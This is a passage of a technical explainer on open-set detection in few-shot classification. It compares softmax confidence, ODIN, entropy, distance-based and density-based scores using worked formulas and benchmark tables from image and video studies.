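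| Training data of the feature extractor | Novel classes | Mean imposture factor, base classes | Mean imposture factor, novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 0.9–1.0% | 5.6–7.4% |
| tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark | tieredImageNet | 0.8% | 4.4–5.2% |
| ImageNet | Aircraft models | 0.1–0.3% | 17.3–21.6% |

The ranges cover different network architectures, and for every architecture, novel classes overlapped at least five times as much as base classes. Boudiaf and colleagues measured both groups on images the networks had not trained on, so memorization cannot explain the difference. Badly estimated prototypes do not explain it either, because the measurements used whole datasets rather than small support sets.

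An episode with several known classes can be harder than these figures suggest, because an unknown query can be mistaken for a known one if it lies close to any of the prototypes. The lowest miniImageNet figure is 5.6%. If five classes are equally spread out, the chance that a random unknown query is closer to some class mean than a random known query is to its own could be up to five times that, or 28%. The AUROC could then be as low as 72%, even with perfect prototypes.

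The aircraft figures also qualify Pearce and colleagues' good results with pre-training. All the networks in that row had trained on ImageNet and separated its classes almost perfectly, but without fine-tuning on aircraft, they separated models of aircraft much less well.

Theory gives some reason to expect less overlap when the base dataset is large. Long training tends to concentrate the embeddings of each training class around their mean, which is called neural collapse. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) studies this by comparing the variance within classes to the distance between them. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, describes a result in which this clustering leads to small errors on new classes, even those with few examples, provided there are enough base classes and enough examples of each.

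Overlap is lower on tieredImageNet than on miniImageNet, which fits this theory. But the theory is about telling the new classes apart, which is easier than rejecting every other class. The aircraft results suggest that having many base classes is not enough if the new classes differ from each other in ways that the base classes did not.

### Noise in the prototypes

A prototype calculated from a few examples also misses the true mean of its class. Suppose the embeddings of a class vary independently around this mean, with variance $s$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The average of $K$ support examples then has variance $s/K$ in each dimension. A known query varies around the same mean with variance $s$, so the variance of the difference between query and prototype is $s + s/K$. Summing over the dimensions gives the expected squared distance:

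$$E\,\|z - c\|^2 = ds\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Suppose a class prototype is the mean of $k$ labelled examples, drawn independently with variance $s$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a new example of that class to the prototype is then $ds(1 + 1/k)$, which is $2ds$ with one labelled example, $1.2ds$ with five and $1.1ds$ with ten. With one labelled example, half of the expected squared distance comes from the prototype's own error.

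Now take an unknown query from a class with the same spread, whose mean is at a squared distance of $\Delta^2$ from the mean of the known class. Its expected squared distance to the prototype is

$$E\,\|z' - c\|^2 = \Delta^2 + ds\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The expected gap between known and unknown queries is therefore $\Delta^2$, however many examples the support set contains. What changes is how much individual queries vary around it. If the embeddings are normally distributed, the difference between the two squared distances has variance

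$$4ds^2\left(1 + \frac{2}{K}\right) + 4s\Delta^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The table shows this for an invented case with $d = 100$, $s = 1$ and $\Delta^2 = 20$. The AUROC is for a detector that uses the distance to this one prototype, and is calculated assuming the difference is approximately normal.

| Examples per class | Expected squared distance, known | Expected squared distance, unknown | Standard deviation of the difference | AUROC |
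|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 220 | 36.9 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 120 | 140 | 25.6 | 78.3% |
| 10 | 110 | 130 | 23.8 | 79.9% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 120 | 21.9 | 81.9% |

Going from one example to five improves the AUROC by 7.7 points. Going from five to ten adds less than 2 points, and an unlimited number would add only 2 more. The remaining errors come from overlap between the two classes, which more support examples can't reduce. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the table illustrates the trend rather than predicting actual scores.

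Prototype noise affects softmax confidence by changing how far one class's score leads another's. Cao, Law and Fidler analysed this lead for prototypical networks with two classes in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019). On average, the correct class leads by the squared distance between the two class means, regardless of the number of examples per class, $K$. The variance of the lead does depend on $K$, and their upper bound on it contains both $1 + 1/K$ and its square. They concluded that accuracy should level off quickly as $K$ grows.

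The same noise can make the classifier confident about an unknown query that is equally close to both classes. In the invented case, a query at a squared distance of 120 from each true mean would get a confidence of 50% if the prototypes were perfect. With one example per class, the difference between its squared distances to the two prototypes has a standard deviation of about 37. This falls to 14 with five examples and 10 with ten, but a difference of 3 is enough for a confidence of 95%. A real network learns the scale of its embedding, so the differences may be much smaller, but they will still vary from one support set to another.

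A network can partly adapt to this noise during training. Cao and colleagues suggest that episodes with few examples train it to reduce the variance within classes, while episodes with more examples train it to move the classes apart. On 1-shot episodes, a network trained on 10-shot episodes was 9 percentage points less accurate than one trained on 1-shot episodes.

### The effect of more examples

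In tests of softmax confidence, additional examples usually improve detection, but often by less than they improve classification.

| Source | Classifier and dataset | Examples per class | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudiaf and colleagues (2023) | SimpleShot, miniImageNet | 1 → 5 | 65.9% → 81.7% | 65.0% → 70.6% |
| Boudiaf and colleagues (2023) | Baseline++, miniImageNet | 1 → 5 | 65.8% → 81.9% | 65.2% → 66.4% |
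| Boudiaf and colleagues (2023) | SimpleShot, tieredImageNet | 1 → 5 | 70.3% → 84.9% | 69.8% → 77.4% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Fine-tuning, CIFAR-FS | 5 → 10 | 80.4% → 85.0% | 72.0% → 74.3% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Prototypical network, CIFAR-FS | 5 → 10 | 80.1% → 83.6% | 75.4% → 75.6% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Hypernetwork, CIFAR-FS | 5 → 10 | 78.9% → 81.6% | 78.4% → 81.4% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Hypernetwork, miniImageNet | 5 → 10 | 72.1% → 75.2% | 72.7% → 75.2% |

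SimpleShot assigns each query to the nearest prototype after centring and rescaling the embeddings, and Baseline++ fits a classifier based on cosine similarity to the support set. With five examples instead of one, the accuracy of both rose by about 16 percentage points on miniImageNet, but their AUROCs rose by only 5.6 and 1.2 points. Additional examples locate the known classes more precisely, which is most of what classification requires, but they don't change the embeddings of unknown queries.

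Mehta and colleagues compared five examples with ten, mainly on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark made from CIFAR-100. The AUROC of their prototypical network barely changed, from 75.42% to 75.55%, which is well within the margin of error. Its FPR@90, the share of unknown queries accepted at the cut-off that accepts 90% of known ones, did not improve either, going from 66.4% to 67.7%. The hypernetwork's AUROC did improve, from 78.38% to 81.42%, but its FPR@90 with ten examples was still 54%.

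The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Boudiaf and colleagues used the same frozen feature extractor for one and five examples, so only the support set changed. Mehta and colleagues also changed the number of examples in training, so their networks differed too. This may be why the prototypical network gained nothing while the other classifiers gained 2 to 3 points.

More examples can also make a classifier more overconfident on unknown queries. Willette and colleagues tested eight methods on miniImageNet, and all eight had higher calibration error on unknown classes with five examples than with one. For MAML, the error rose from 29.0% to 42.4%. This doesn't necessarily reduce the AUROC, because confidence on known queries may rise too. But a confidence cut-off chosen on 1-shot episodes could accept many more unknown queries in 5-shot episodes.

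## How well softmax confidence detects unknown classes in tests

In few-shot tests on photographs, softmax confidence is higher for a query from a known class than for one from an unknown class about three times out of four. A cut-off that accepts 90% of known queries also accepts well over half of the unknown ones. Several newer scores perform worse than softmax confidence.

### The HyperMix test

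Mehta and colleagues ran a detailed comparison of confidence scores on CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet to evaluate their own method, HyperMix. The two datasets have the same numbers of classes and images, but CIFAR-FS images are only 32 pixels wide, compared with 84 for miniImageNet.

Mehta and colleagues trained a ResNet-12, a small image network that outputs 640 features, on the base classes to predict each image's class and which of four rotations it had. They then used it as the feature extractor in several few-shot classifiers. Each test episode had ten queries from the episode's known classes and ten unknown queries from the 15 novel classes outside it.

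The table shows how softmax confidence performs with five examples per class. It also converts FPR@90 into average counts for the 20 queries in an episode, with the cut-off set to accept nine of the ten known queries.

| Classifier and dataset | AUROC | FPR@90 | Accepted (known + unknown) | Rejected (known + unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-FS | 72.00% | 75.20% | 9 + 7.5 | 1 + 2.5 |
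| Prototypical network, CIFAR-FS | 75.42% | 66.42% | 9 + 6.6 | 1 + 3.4 |
| Hypernetwork, CIFAR-FS | 78.38% | 57.65% | 9 + 5.8 | 1 + 4.2 |
| Hypernetwork, miniImageNet | 72.70% | 69.97% | 9 + 7.0 | 1 + 3.0 |
| Random scores | 50% | 90% | 9 + 9 | 1 + 1 |

The prototypical network accepts and labels 15.6 of the 20 queries. It classifies 80.1% of the 10 known queries correctly, so at most eight of those labels can be right. Without rejection, eight of 20 labels would be right. Softmax confidence therefore raises the share of correct labels from 40% to about 50% at best, but rejects one known query in ten. For the hypernetwork on CIFAR-FS, the share is at most 53%.

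### ODIN and entropy

ODIN, a well-known extension of softmax confidence, divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before softmax and makes a small change to the input image.

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. With only two classes, this lowers every confidence but keeps the queries in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose query A has squared distances 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3 from five prototypes, query B has 1, 1.5, 11, 11 and 11, and the softmax is taken over the negative squared distances. At temperature 1, A has the higher confidence (0.65 against 0.62), but at temperature 10, B does (0.33 against 0.23).

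| Temperature | Confidence, query A | Confidence, query B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.234 | 0.327 |

At a temperature of 1, softmax confidence depends most on the second-ranked class, which is close for B. Raising the temperature to 10 gives the other classes more weight, and B is much farther than A from three of them. At any temperature, adding the same constant to every class's score leaves the softmax output unchanged.

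The other step is called input perturbation. ODIN computes how the logarithm of the largest probability would respond to a change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p(k \mid x; T)\right)$$

The classifier then processes the changed image, and its softmax confidence is the score. The method works if the change raises confidence more for known inputs than for unknown ones.

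In the few-shot test, ODIN did about as well as plain softmax confidence. With the 5-shot hypernetwork, ODIN's AUROC was 78.73% on CIFAR-FS, compared with 78.38% for softmax confidence, and 72.86% on miniImageNet, compared with 72.70%. With the prototypical network, ODIN's AUROC was slightly lower, at 75.31% compared with 75.42%. All these differences are within the margins of error. Mehta and colleagues chose ODIN's settings on the validation classes. The best temperature for the 5-shot hypernetwork was 1, which has no effect, so its small gains came from the input perturbation alone.

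Entropy uses the same probabilities as softmax confidence but takes all of them into account:

$$H = -\sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

The entropy of the softmax probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally, so a detector rejects queries with high entropy. Entropy and softmax confidence can rank queries differently. A query with probabilities of 60% and 40% for two classes has an entropy of 0.67, while a query with 65% for one class and 8.75% for each of the other four has an entropy of 1.13. A detector using softmax confidence would reject the first query before the second, and one using entropy would do the reverse.

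Entropy did worse than softmax confidence on the same 5-shot hypernetworks. Its AUROC was about 9 points lower on CIFAR-FS (69.67%) and about 10 points lower on miniImageNet (62.73%). A gap this large is surprising because both scores are computed from the same five probabilities and rank the clearest cases the same way.

The 10-shot entropy results are also suspicious, because the paper gives the same AUROC (71.92% ± 0.41) and FPR@90 (69.02% ± 0.71) for both datasets. This is probably a copying error, and the miniImageNet figures are more likely to be the wrong ones. They would mean that going from five examples to ten raised entropy's AUROC on that dataset by 9 points, while softmax confidence gained only 2.5. In a separate test on miniImageNet with 10% of the support images replaced, entropy reached only 63.03%.

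### Why a weak score is hard to beat

Mehta and colleagues concluded that softmax confidence and ODIN were more reliable than the other general-purpose scores they tested. On the 5-shot hypernetworks, softmax confidence beat two newer scores, pNML and one based on Mahalanobis distance, by about 12 to 18 points of AUROC. Methods that train on unknown examples outperformed softmax confidence on the hypernetwork, but not on the prototypical network.

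This result is compatible with an earlier one that seems to contradict it. Wang, Vicol and colleagues applied softmax confidence to a prototypical network when they introduced the task, and Kvinge and colleagues report that the method "struggled" to detect unknown queries. A detector that accepts 6.6 of every 10 unknown queries performs poorly, but it can still be better than alternatives that accept 8.

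The studies also compared softmax confidence with different detectors. Wang, Vicol and colleagues proposed detectors designed for few-shot classifiers, including one that uses the distance from the query to the nearest prototype. Mehta and colleagues did not test that one. Their results show that softmax confidence beats some scores developed for ordinary classifiers, but not that a query's distance from the prototypes is a poor signal.

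Recent work on open-set recognition more generally suggests that the ranking of scores depends on the feature extractor. *Open Horizons* (2025) compares four scores on three frozen feature extractors. One of them, CLIP, was trained on captioned images. The nearest-neighbour score, like the Mahalanobis score, measures distance in the embedding. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Feature extractor | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
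|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.05% | 64.64% | 48.10% | 52.61% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 65.73% | 70.64% | 49.06% | 50.90% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 84.47% | 87.46% | 87.68% | 87.95% |

With the first two extractors, softmax confidence beats both distance-based scores, which range from slightly worse than guessing to a little better. With CLIP, softmax confidence ranks last, although its AUROC is 24 points higher than with ResNet-50. Changing the feature extractor matters much more than switching from softmax confidence to energy, which adds 3 to 5 points in every row.

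*Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports that two newer scores, PostMax and NNGuide, each beat softmax confidence on only one of two animal datasets. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 93.13% on a dataset of African animals and 91.22% on a Swedish one. PostMax had the highest AUROC on the African dataset, at 94.21%, but dropped to 80.62% on the Swedish one. NNGuide was slightly worse than softmax confidence on the African dataset but had the highest AUROC on the Swedish one, at 97.82%. Choosing either newer score before seeing the data would therefore be a risk.

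These two comparisons make Mehta and colleagues' result less surprising, since they show that a newer score can lose to softmax confidence in other tests too, on a particular dataset or feature extractor. However, neither comparison measures performance in few-shot episodes, where the known classes change each time.

### Wrong labels in the support set

With only a few examples per class, one wrong label can move a prototype far. Mehta and colleagues tested this by replacing some support images with images from classes outside the episode, while keeping the original labels. They paired each known class with one outside class, so the wrong images in a class all moved its prototype in the same direction. This imitates a labeller who confuses two similar classes.

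A simple calculation shows why this harms detection. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the support images of known class 1 come from its paired outside class. If $c_1$ and $u_1$ are the mean embeddings of the two classes, the prototype lies on average at

$$(1-\eta)\,c_1 + \eta\,u_1$$

If the same share $\eta$ of images is wrong in every known class, and all class means, known and unknown, are the same distance $D$ apart, then a query at $c_1$ is closer to its own prototype than to any other by $(1-\eta)D^2$ in squared Euclidean distance. A query at $u_1$, which the detector should reject, is also closer to the prototype of class 1 than to any other, by $\eta D^2$.

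With correct labels, the unknown query has no lead, and its class probabilities are equal. As the share of mislabeled images grows, the known query's lead shrinks and the unknown query's lead grows by the same amount. At $\eta = 0.5$ the two leads are equal, and softmax confidence doesn't separate the two queries. The table lists these leads beside the AUROCs that Mehta and colleagues measured for softmax confidence in a hypernetwork. A hypernetwork averages classifier weights, not embeddings, over the support examples, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the AUROCs.

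| Wrong support images | Calculated lead, known query | Calculated lead, unknown query | Measured AUROC, CIFAR-FS | Measured AUROC, miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.9D^2$ | $0.1D^2$ | 79.93% | 73.75% |
| 20% | $0.8D^2$ | $0.2D^2$ | 77.35% | 71.04% |
| 30% | $0.7D^2$ | $0.3D^2$ | 72.17% | 66.77% |
| 40% | $0.6D^2$ | $0.4D^2$ | 63.88% | 60.13% |

On CIFAR-FS, the FPR@90 rose from 57.15% at 10% noise to 78.42% at 40%. In an episode with ten unknown queries, the detector would accept about six as known at 10% noise and about eight at 40%.

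Mehta and colleagues do not say how many examples per class they used in this test. The AUROC with 10% wrong images, 79.93%, is higher than their 5-shot result with correct labels and lower than their 10-shot result, so they probably used ten. If so, 10% wrong images lower the AUROC by only 1.5 points, but four wrong images out of ten in each class lower it by 17.5.

Changing the score did not help much. ODIN stayed within half a point of softmax confidence at every noise level on both datasets. Entropy was 8.3 points behind on CIFAR-FS at 10% noise but only 0.6 points behind at 40%. All these scores use the same classifier, so the classes it misplaces affect all of them.

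### Choosing a cut-off

AUROC measures how well a score ranks queries, but a working detector also needs a cut-off. FPR@90 uses one, but researchers set it using the labels of the test queries, which a user of the classifier doesn't have.

Suppose a test has two episodes with one known and one unknown query each.

| Episode | Confidence, known query | Confidence, unknown query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
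| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In each episode the known query scores higher than the unknown one, so each AUROC is 100%, and so is the average. Pooling the four queries gives four pairs of a known and an unknown query. The known query scores higher in three of them, but the known query from episode 2 scores lower than the unknown query from episode 1, so the pooled AUROC is 75%.

No single cut-off works for both episodes, because it would have to be between 0.7 and 0.9 for episode 1 and between 0.4 and 0.6 for episode 2. A cut-off of 0.8 rejects the known query in episode 2, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts the unknown query in episode 1, and a cut-off of 0.65 makes both mistakes.

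The average AUROC describes a system that can find a good cut-off for each new task, while the pooled AUROC is closer to describing a system with one fixed cut-off. In a pooled test with 400 episodes of equal size, 399 of every 400 pairs contain queries from different episodes.

*Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2020) describes a simulation of 45,000 few-shot tasks with a classifier that rejects queries scoring below a threshold. The best threshold ranged widely between 0 and 1 across tasks, and overall performance depended heavily on the threshold chosen. The classifier had special training for open-set recognition, so the best threshold for plain softmax confidence might vary more or less.

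In ordinary open-set recognition, users can set the cut-off on data held out of training. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), for example, classifies types of epileptic seizure from recordings of brain activity. Each known class has recordings from at least 12 people, and the cut-off is set on known seizures from a separate group of people. This method requires many examples of the known seizures, though none of unknown ones.

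A few-shot user could try something similar with the support set. In a 5-way 5-shot task, the user could leave out one support image, compute its class prototype from the other four, and record the confidence for the image left out. Doing this for every image gives 25 scores for known inputs. If the user sets the cut-off at the third-lowest score, two of the 25 images (8%) fall below it. But with so few scores, the detector's true rejection rate for known queries could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%, even if the scores were independent and typical of later queries. The scores also don't measure how many unknown queries the detector would accept. The method doesn't work with one example per class, because leaving out that example removes the class.

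Another option is to choose the cut-off on practice episodes built from the validation classes, which have labels, and then use it for the new task. This works if known queries get similar confidences in the practice episodes and the new task, and unknown queries do too. But the best cut-off varied widely in the simulation, which suggests that one chosen this way would be wrong for many tasks. Some researchers avoid choosing a cut-off in ordinary open-set tests too. *SmoothOperator* (2026) rejects open-set accuracy as a measure because estimating the cut-off requires a substitute dataset, often from a different source.

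The same lack of data affects the choice of other settings, such as ODIN's temperature or the number of fine-tuning steps. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, point out that many few-shot methods chose such settings on a labelled validation set, or even on the test set, which makes their results look better than a user could expect. The paper measures accuracy on known classes, including unusual images of them, rather than rejection of unknown classes, but its warning applies at least as much to rejection, where a user also has to choose a cut-off.

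### A 2026 benchmark of human actions in video

Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, tested a fixed cut-off. Their classifiers learn five human actions from one or five videos per action, then process query videos from the same dataset, half of which show other actions. The network samples eight frames from each video.

Berti and colleagues used softmax confidence as the basic detector for STRM, one of their two classifiers. STRM compares features of the query's frames with those of the support videos, and its logits are negative distances, as in a prototypical network. They report AUROC, which measures the detector's performance across all cut-offs, and the share of queries it correctly accepts or rejects at a cut-off of 0.5. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results with five examples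 per class.

| Dataset | Classification accuracy | AUROC | Correct accept or reject decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 95.48% | 86.79% | 51.20% |
| NTURGBD | 95.14% | 74.69% | 50.85% |
| HMDB51 | 75.92% | 70.49% | 52.18% |
| SSv2 | 65.25% | 61.94% | 53.98% |
| Diving48 | 74.74% | 58.92% | 52.91% |

The AUROCs range from 59% to 87%, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the detector is hardly better than guessing on any dataset. Even on UCF101, where its AUROC is highest, only 51.20% of its decisions are correct, probably because almost all queries, including unknown ones, score above 0.5. If the detector accepted every known query on UCF101, it rejected only about one in 40 unknown queries.

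A better cut-off would improve these decisions without changing the network. Training can also move the scores to a more useful range. When Berti and colleagues trained STRM to spread its probabilities evenly on unknown queries, the AUROC on UCF101 rose by less than 4 points, to 90.35%, but the share of correct decisions at the same cut-off rose to 75.71%. A test that reported only AUROC would not show most of that improvement.

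The other classifier Berti and colleagues tested, SAFSAR, uses cosine similarities as logits. They compared its softmax confidence with its largest logit, which is the similarity between the query and the closest class. On SSv2 with one example per class, the largest logit was consistently better at detecting unknown classes. They attribute this to softmax discarding the size of the logits, which follows from its shift invariance.

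*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) also reports a lower AUROC for softmax confidence (93.7%) than for the largest logit (96.6%) on the image benchmark CIFAR+1.

Because of this result, Berti and colleagues used the largest logit as SAFSAR's basic detector in the rest of the benchmark, although their tables label it "Softmax". SAFSAR's AUROCs with five examples per class, from 71.49% on Diving48 to 98.03% on UCF101, therefore come from the largest logit rather than softmax confidence. They are higher than STRM's on every dataset, but SAFSAR also has a stronger feature extractor and uses information from text, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from using the largest logit.

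### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Berti and colleagues also found that datasets with higher classification accuracy tended to have higher AUROCs. The correlation across the five datasets was 0.84 for STRM with five examples per class. For SAFSAR, it was 0.99 with one example and 0.97 with five. They suggest that classification and unknown-class detection both benefit from an embedding in which each class forms a tight, separate cluster.

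Each correlation between accuracy and detection rests on only five datasets, and a dataset with easily distinguished actions makes both classification and detection easier, whatever the classifier. The correlations therefore don't show that a user could improve detection just by making the classifier more accurate. STRM was almost equally accurate on UCF101 and NTURGBD, but its AUROC differed by 12 points between them.

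In the test by Mehta and colleagues, the relationship between accuracy and AUROC reverses when comparing classifiers on the same dataset. On CIFAR-FS with five examples per class, fine-tuning had the highest accuracy of the three basic classifiers but the lowest AUROC, while the hypernetwork had the lowest accuracy but the highest AUROC. Their accuracies differ by only 1.5 points, but the result still shows that a user can't pick the better detector by choosing the more accurate classifier.

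## Scores based on distance and density

Softmax confidence depends on the differences between a query's distances to the prototypes, not on how large those distances are. The distance to the nearest prototype and the energy score both depend on how large they are, so they can reject distant queries that softmax accepts with high confidence. Other scores also estimate the spread of each class, which is difficult with only five examples per class.

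### MinDist and energy

When Wang, Vicol and colleagues introduced the task, they proposed a score now known as MinDist, short for minimum distance. As Kvinge and colleagues define it, MinDist is the negative distance from the query's embedding $z$ to the nearest prototype:

$$\text{MinDist}(z) = -\min_k \|z - c_k\|$$

A detector rejects any query whose MinDist is below a cut-off. The formula uses plain Euclidean distance, but squared distance ranks queries in the same order.

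Energy combines the distances to all the prototypes. In a prototypical network, the logits are the negative distances $-d_k$, so the energy is

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{-d_k}$$

The nearest prototype contributes the largest term to the sum. If the query is far from every prototype, all the terms are small and the energy is high, so a detector rejects queries with high energy.

Energy computed from squared distances also measures density if the known classes are equally common and each forms a normally distributed cluster around its prototype, with variance ½ in every direction. In that case, $e^{-E}$ is proportional to the density of known examples at $z$, so high energy means that few known examples would fall near $z$.

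### Softmax confidence as a difference

Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest of the distances. The nearest class has the highest probability, and the logarithm of that probability is

$$\log \max_k p(k \mid x) = \log \frac{e^{-d_{\min}}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}} = -d_{\min} - \log \sum_j e^{-d_j} = E - d_{\min}$$

The logarithm of softmax confidence is therefore the energy minus the smallest distance. In the dalmatian example, the squared distances are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The energy is 0.809 and the smallest distance is 1, so the difference is −0.191, which gives a confidence of 82.6%. Adding 1,000 to every distance adds 1,000 to both terms and leaves the difference unchanged.

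The two terms always stay close together. The sum in the energy is at least $e^{-d_{\min}}$ and at most $N$ times that, where $N$ is the number of classes, so

$$d_{\min} - \log N \le E \le d_{\min}$$

With five classes, the energy is at most 1.61 below the smallest squared distance, so when these distances are in the hundreds, energy and MinDist give almost the same ranking. Softmax confidence depends only on the small gap between the energy and the smallest squared distance.

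The table applies the scores to the earlier example with prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 0), using squared distances.

| Query | Smallest squared distance | Energy | Energy minus distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.018 | −0.018 | 0.982 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.307 | −0.693 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| (−10, 0) | 100 | 100 | practically 0 | practically 1 |
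| (0, 100) | 10,000 | 9,999.982 | −0.018 | 0.982 |

The query at (0, 100) has the same softmax confidence as a query at the first prototype, but its energy is 10,000 higher. A cut-off at a squared distance of 4 accepts only queries within a distance of 2 of a prototype, so it rejects both (−10, 0) and (0, 100).

Both scores are worse at detecting unknown queries that lie between two classes. MinDist is the same at (1, 0), which is between the prototypes, as at (−1, 0). Energy is lower at (1, 0) because both prototypes contribute to the density there. An unknown query midway between dalmatian and lion would get low softmax confidence, but its energy could be as low as that of many known queries.

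### Where absolute distance fails

A single distance cut-off is appropriate only if all classes are equally spread out. Suppose the embedding has 100 dimensions and each prototype is the mean of five examples. By the formula derived earlier, a known query's expected squared distance to its own prototype is 120 if the class has variance 1 in each dimension, and 240 if it has variance 2. An unknown query at a squared distance of 180 from the tighter class's prototype is unusually far away for that class. A cut-off of 150 rejects this query, but also rejects almost every known query from the looser class. A cut-off of 250 accepts the unknown query. In *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Easwaran and Genest criticize earlier few-shot methods for ignoring such differences in diversity between classes.

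The scale of the distances can also change from one episode to the next. If every distance in an episode doubles, the ranking of its queries and its AUROC stay the same, but a cut-off chosen on other episodes becomes too low. Changing the number of support examples has a similar effect. With variance 1 and normally distributed embeddings, a cut-off of 150 accepts about 95% of known queries when each class has five examples. With one example per class, the prototypes are noisier, and the same cut-off rejects about 97% of known queries.

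Unknown queries that resemble a known class are a problem at any scale. If a malamute's embedding lies inside the dalmatian cluster, it has a small distance to that class, low energy and often high softmax confidence.

Softmax can even have an advantage here, because it discards the shared part of the distances, which contains noise as well as information. As shown earlier, variation outside the four directions that separate five prototypes changes all five distances equally. Some of this variation comes from ordinary differences between images of the same class. If the unknown classes differ from the known ones mainly in those four directions, the shared part is mostly noise and discarding it helps, but if they differ in other directions, discarding it loses useful information. Which case applies depends on the feature extractor and the classes.

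Few published tests compare MinDist directly with softmax confidence on the same few-shot classifier. In the benchmark by Kvinge and colleagues, MinDist reached an AUROC of 88.6% on CIFAR-100, but none of the competing methods used plain softmax confidence. The closest comparison on visual data is by Berti and colleagues, who found that similarity to the nearest class detected unknown actions better than softmax confidence did.

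### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance corrects for differences in spread by measuring distance relative to how much a class varies in each direction. It requires the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the class, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together:

$$D^2(z, c) = (z - c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - c)$$

Suppose a class has variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation between the two. A query 3 units to the right of the prototype has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/9 = 1, while a query 3 units above the prototype has 9/1 = 9. Mahalanobis distance equals Euclidean distance when the variance is 1 in every direction.

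With thousands of examples, researchers can estimate $\Sigma$ from the data. With $K$ support examples, the usual estimate is

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (f(x_i) - c)(f(x_i) - c)^\top$$

The covariance estimate uses each example's deviation from the prototype. The prototype is the mean of the examples, so the deviations sum to zero and the last one follows from the others. With five examples, at most four deviations are linearly independent, so the estimate has rank at most 4.

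The feature extractor of Mehta and colleagues outputs 640 features, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 636 directions. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ therefore has no inverse. Dividing by a variance of zero would put any query that deviates in those directions infinitely far away, and a new image of a known class will almost certainly deviate in them.

Pooling the classes helps only a little. Deep Mahalanobis, the method that Mehta and colleagues tested, uses one covariance matrix for all classes. In a 5-way 5-shot episode, at most 20 of the 25 examples' deviations from their class means are independent, so the matrix has rank at most 20. With ten examples per class, the rank is at most 45. A full covariance matrix in 640 dimensions has 205,120 distinct entries.

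The two common workarounds for a covariance matrix without an inverse do not supply the missing information. A pseudo-inverse ignores the directions with zero estimated variance, so the score uses at most 20 of the 640 directions. Adding a small constant to every variance makes the matrix invertible, but deviations in the zero-variance directions then dominate the score for both known and unknown queries.

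### pNML

The other score, predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML), measures how easily a single query could change the classifier. It is defined by refitting the classifier once for each possible label, with the query added to the training data under that label. If the query resembles the training data, the existing examples constrain the classifier and the new label makes little difference. If the query lies in a direction that the training data do not cover, the refitted classifier can fit almost any label for it.

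For a single-layer classifier, there is a formula that avoids the refitting. With class probabilities $p_i$, the score, called the regret, is

$$\Gamma = \log \sum_i \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_i^{\,a}(1 - p_i)}$$

The number $a$ depends on the query's embedding and on the inverse of a matrix built from the training embeddings. At $a = 0$, each term equals $p_i$, so the terms add up to 1 and the regret is zero. A larger $a$ increases every term and therefore the regret. Mehta and colleagues used $1 - \Gamma$ as the confidence score.

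The matrix inverse causes the same problem here as in Mahalanobis distance. In a 5-way 5-shot episode, the 25 support embeddings span at most 25 dimensions of the 640-dimensional embedding space, so the embedding of a new image lies largely outside their span even when the image belongs to a known class.

The table compares both scores with softmax confidence on the hypernetwork, in AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-FS, 5 examples | CIFAR-FS, 10 examples | miniImageNet, 5 examples | miniImageNet, 10 examples |
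|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.38% | 81.42% | 72.70% | 75.24% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.67% | 67.48% | 61.00% | 63.58% |
| pNML | 60.41% | 66.43% | 56.32% | 62.11% |

With five examples on CIFAR-FS, the FPR@90 was 80.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 57.7% for softmax confidence. In an episode with ten unknown queries, the classifier would accept about eight of them using Mahalanobis distance and about six using softmax confidence. The prototypical network had a smaller gap in AUROC, with 66.24% for Mahalanobis distance and 75.42% for softmax confidence.

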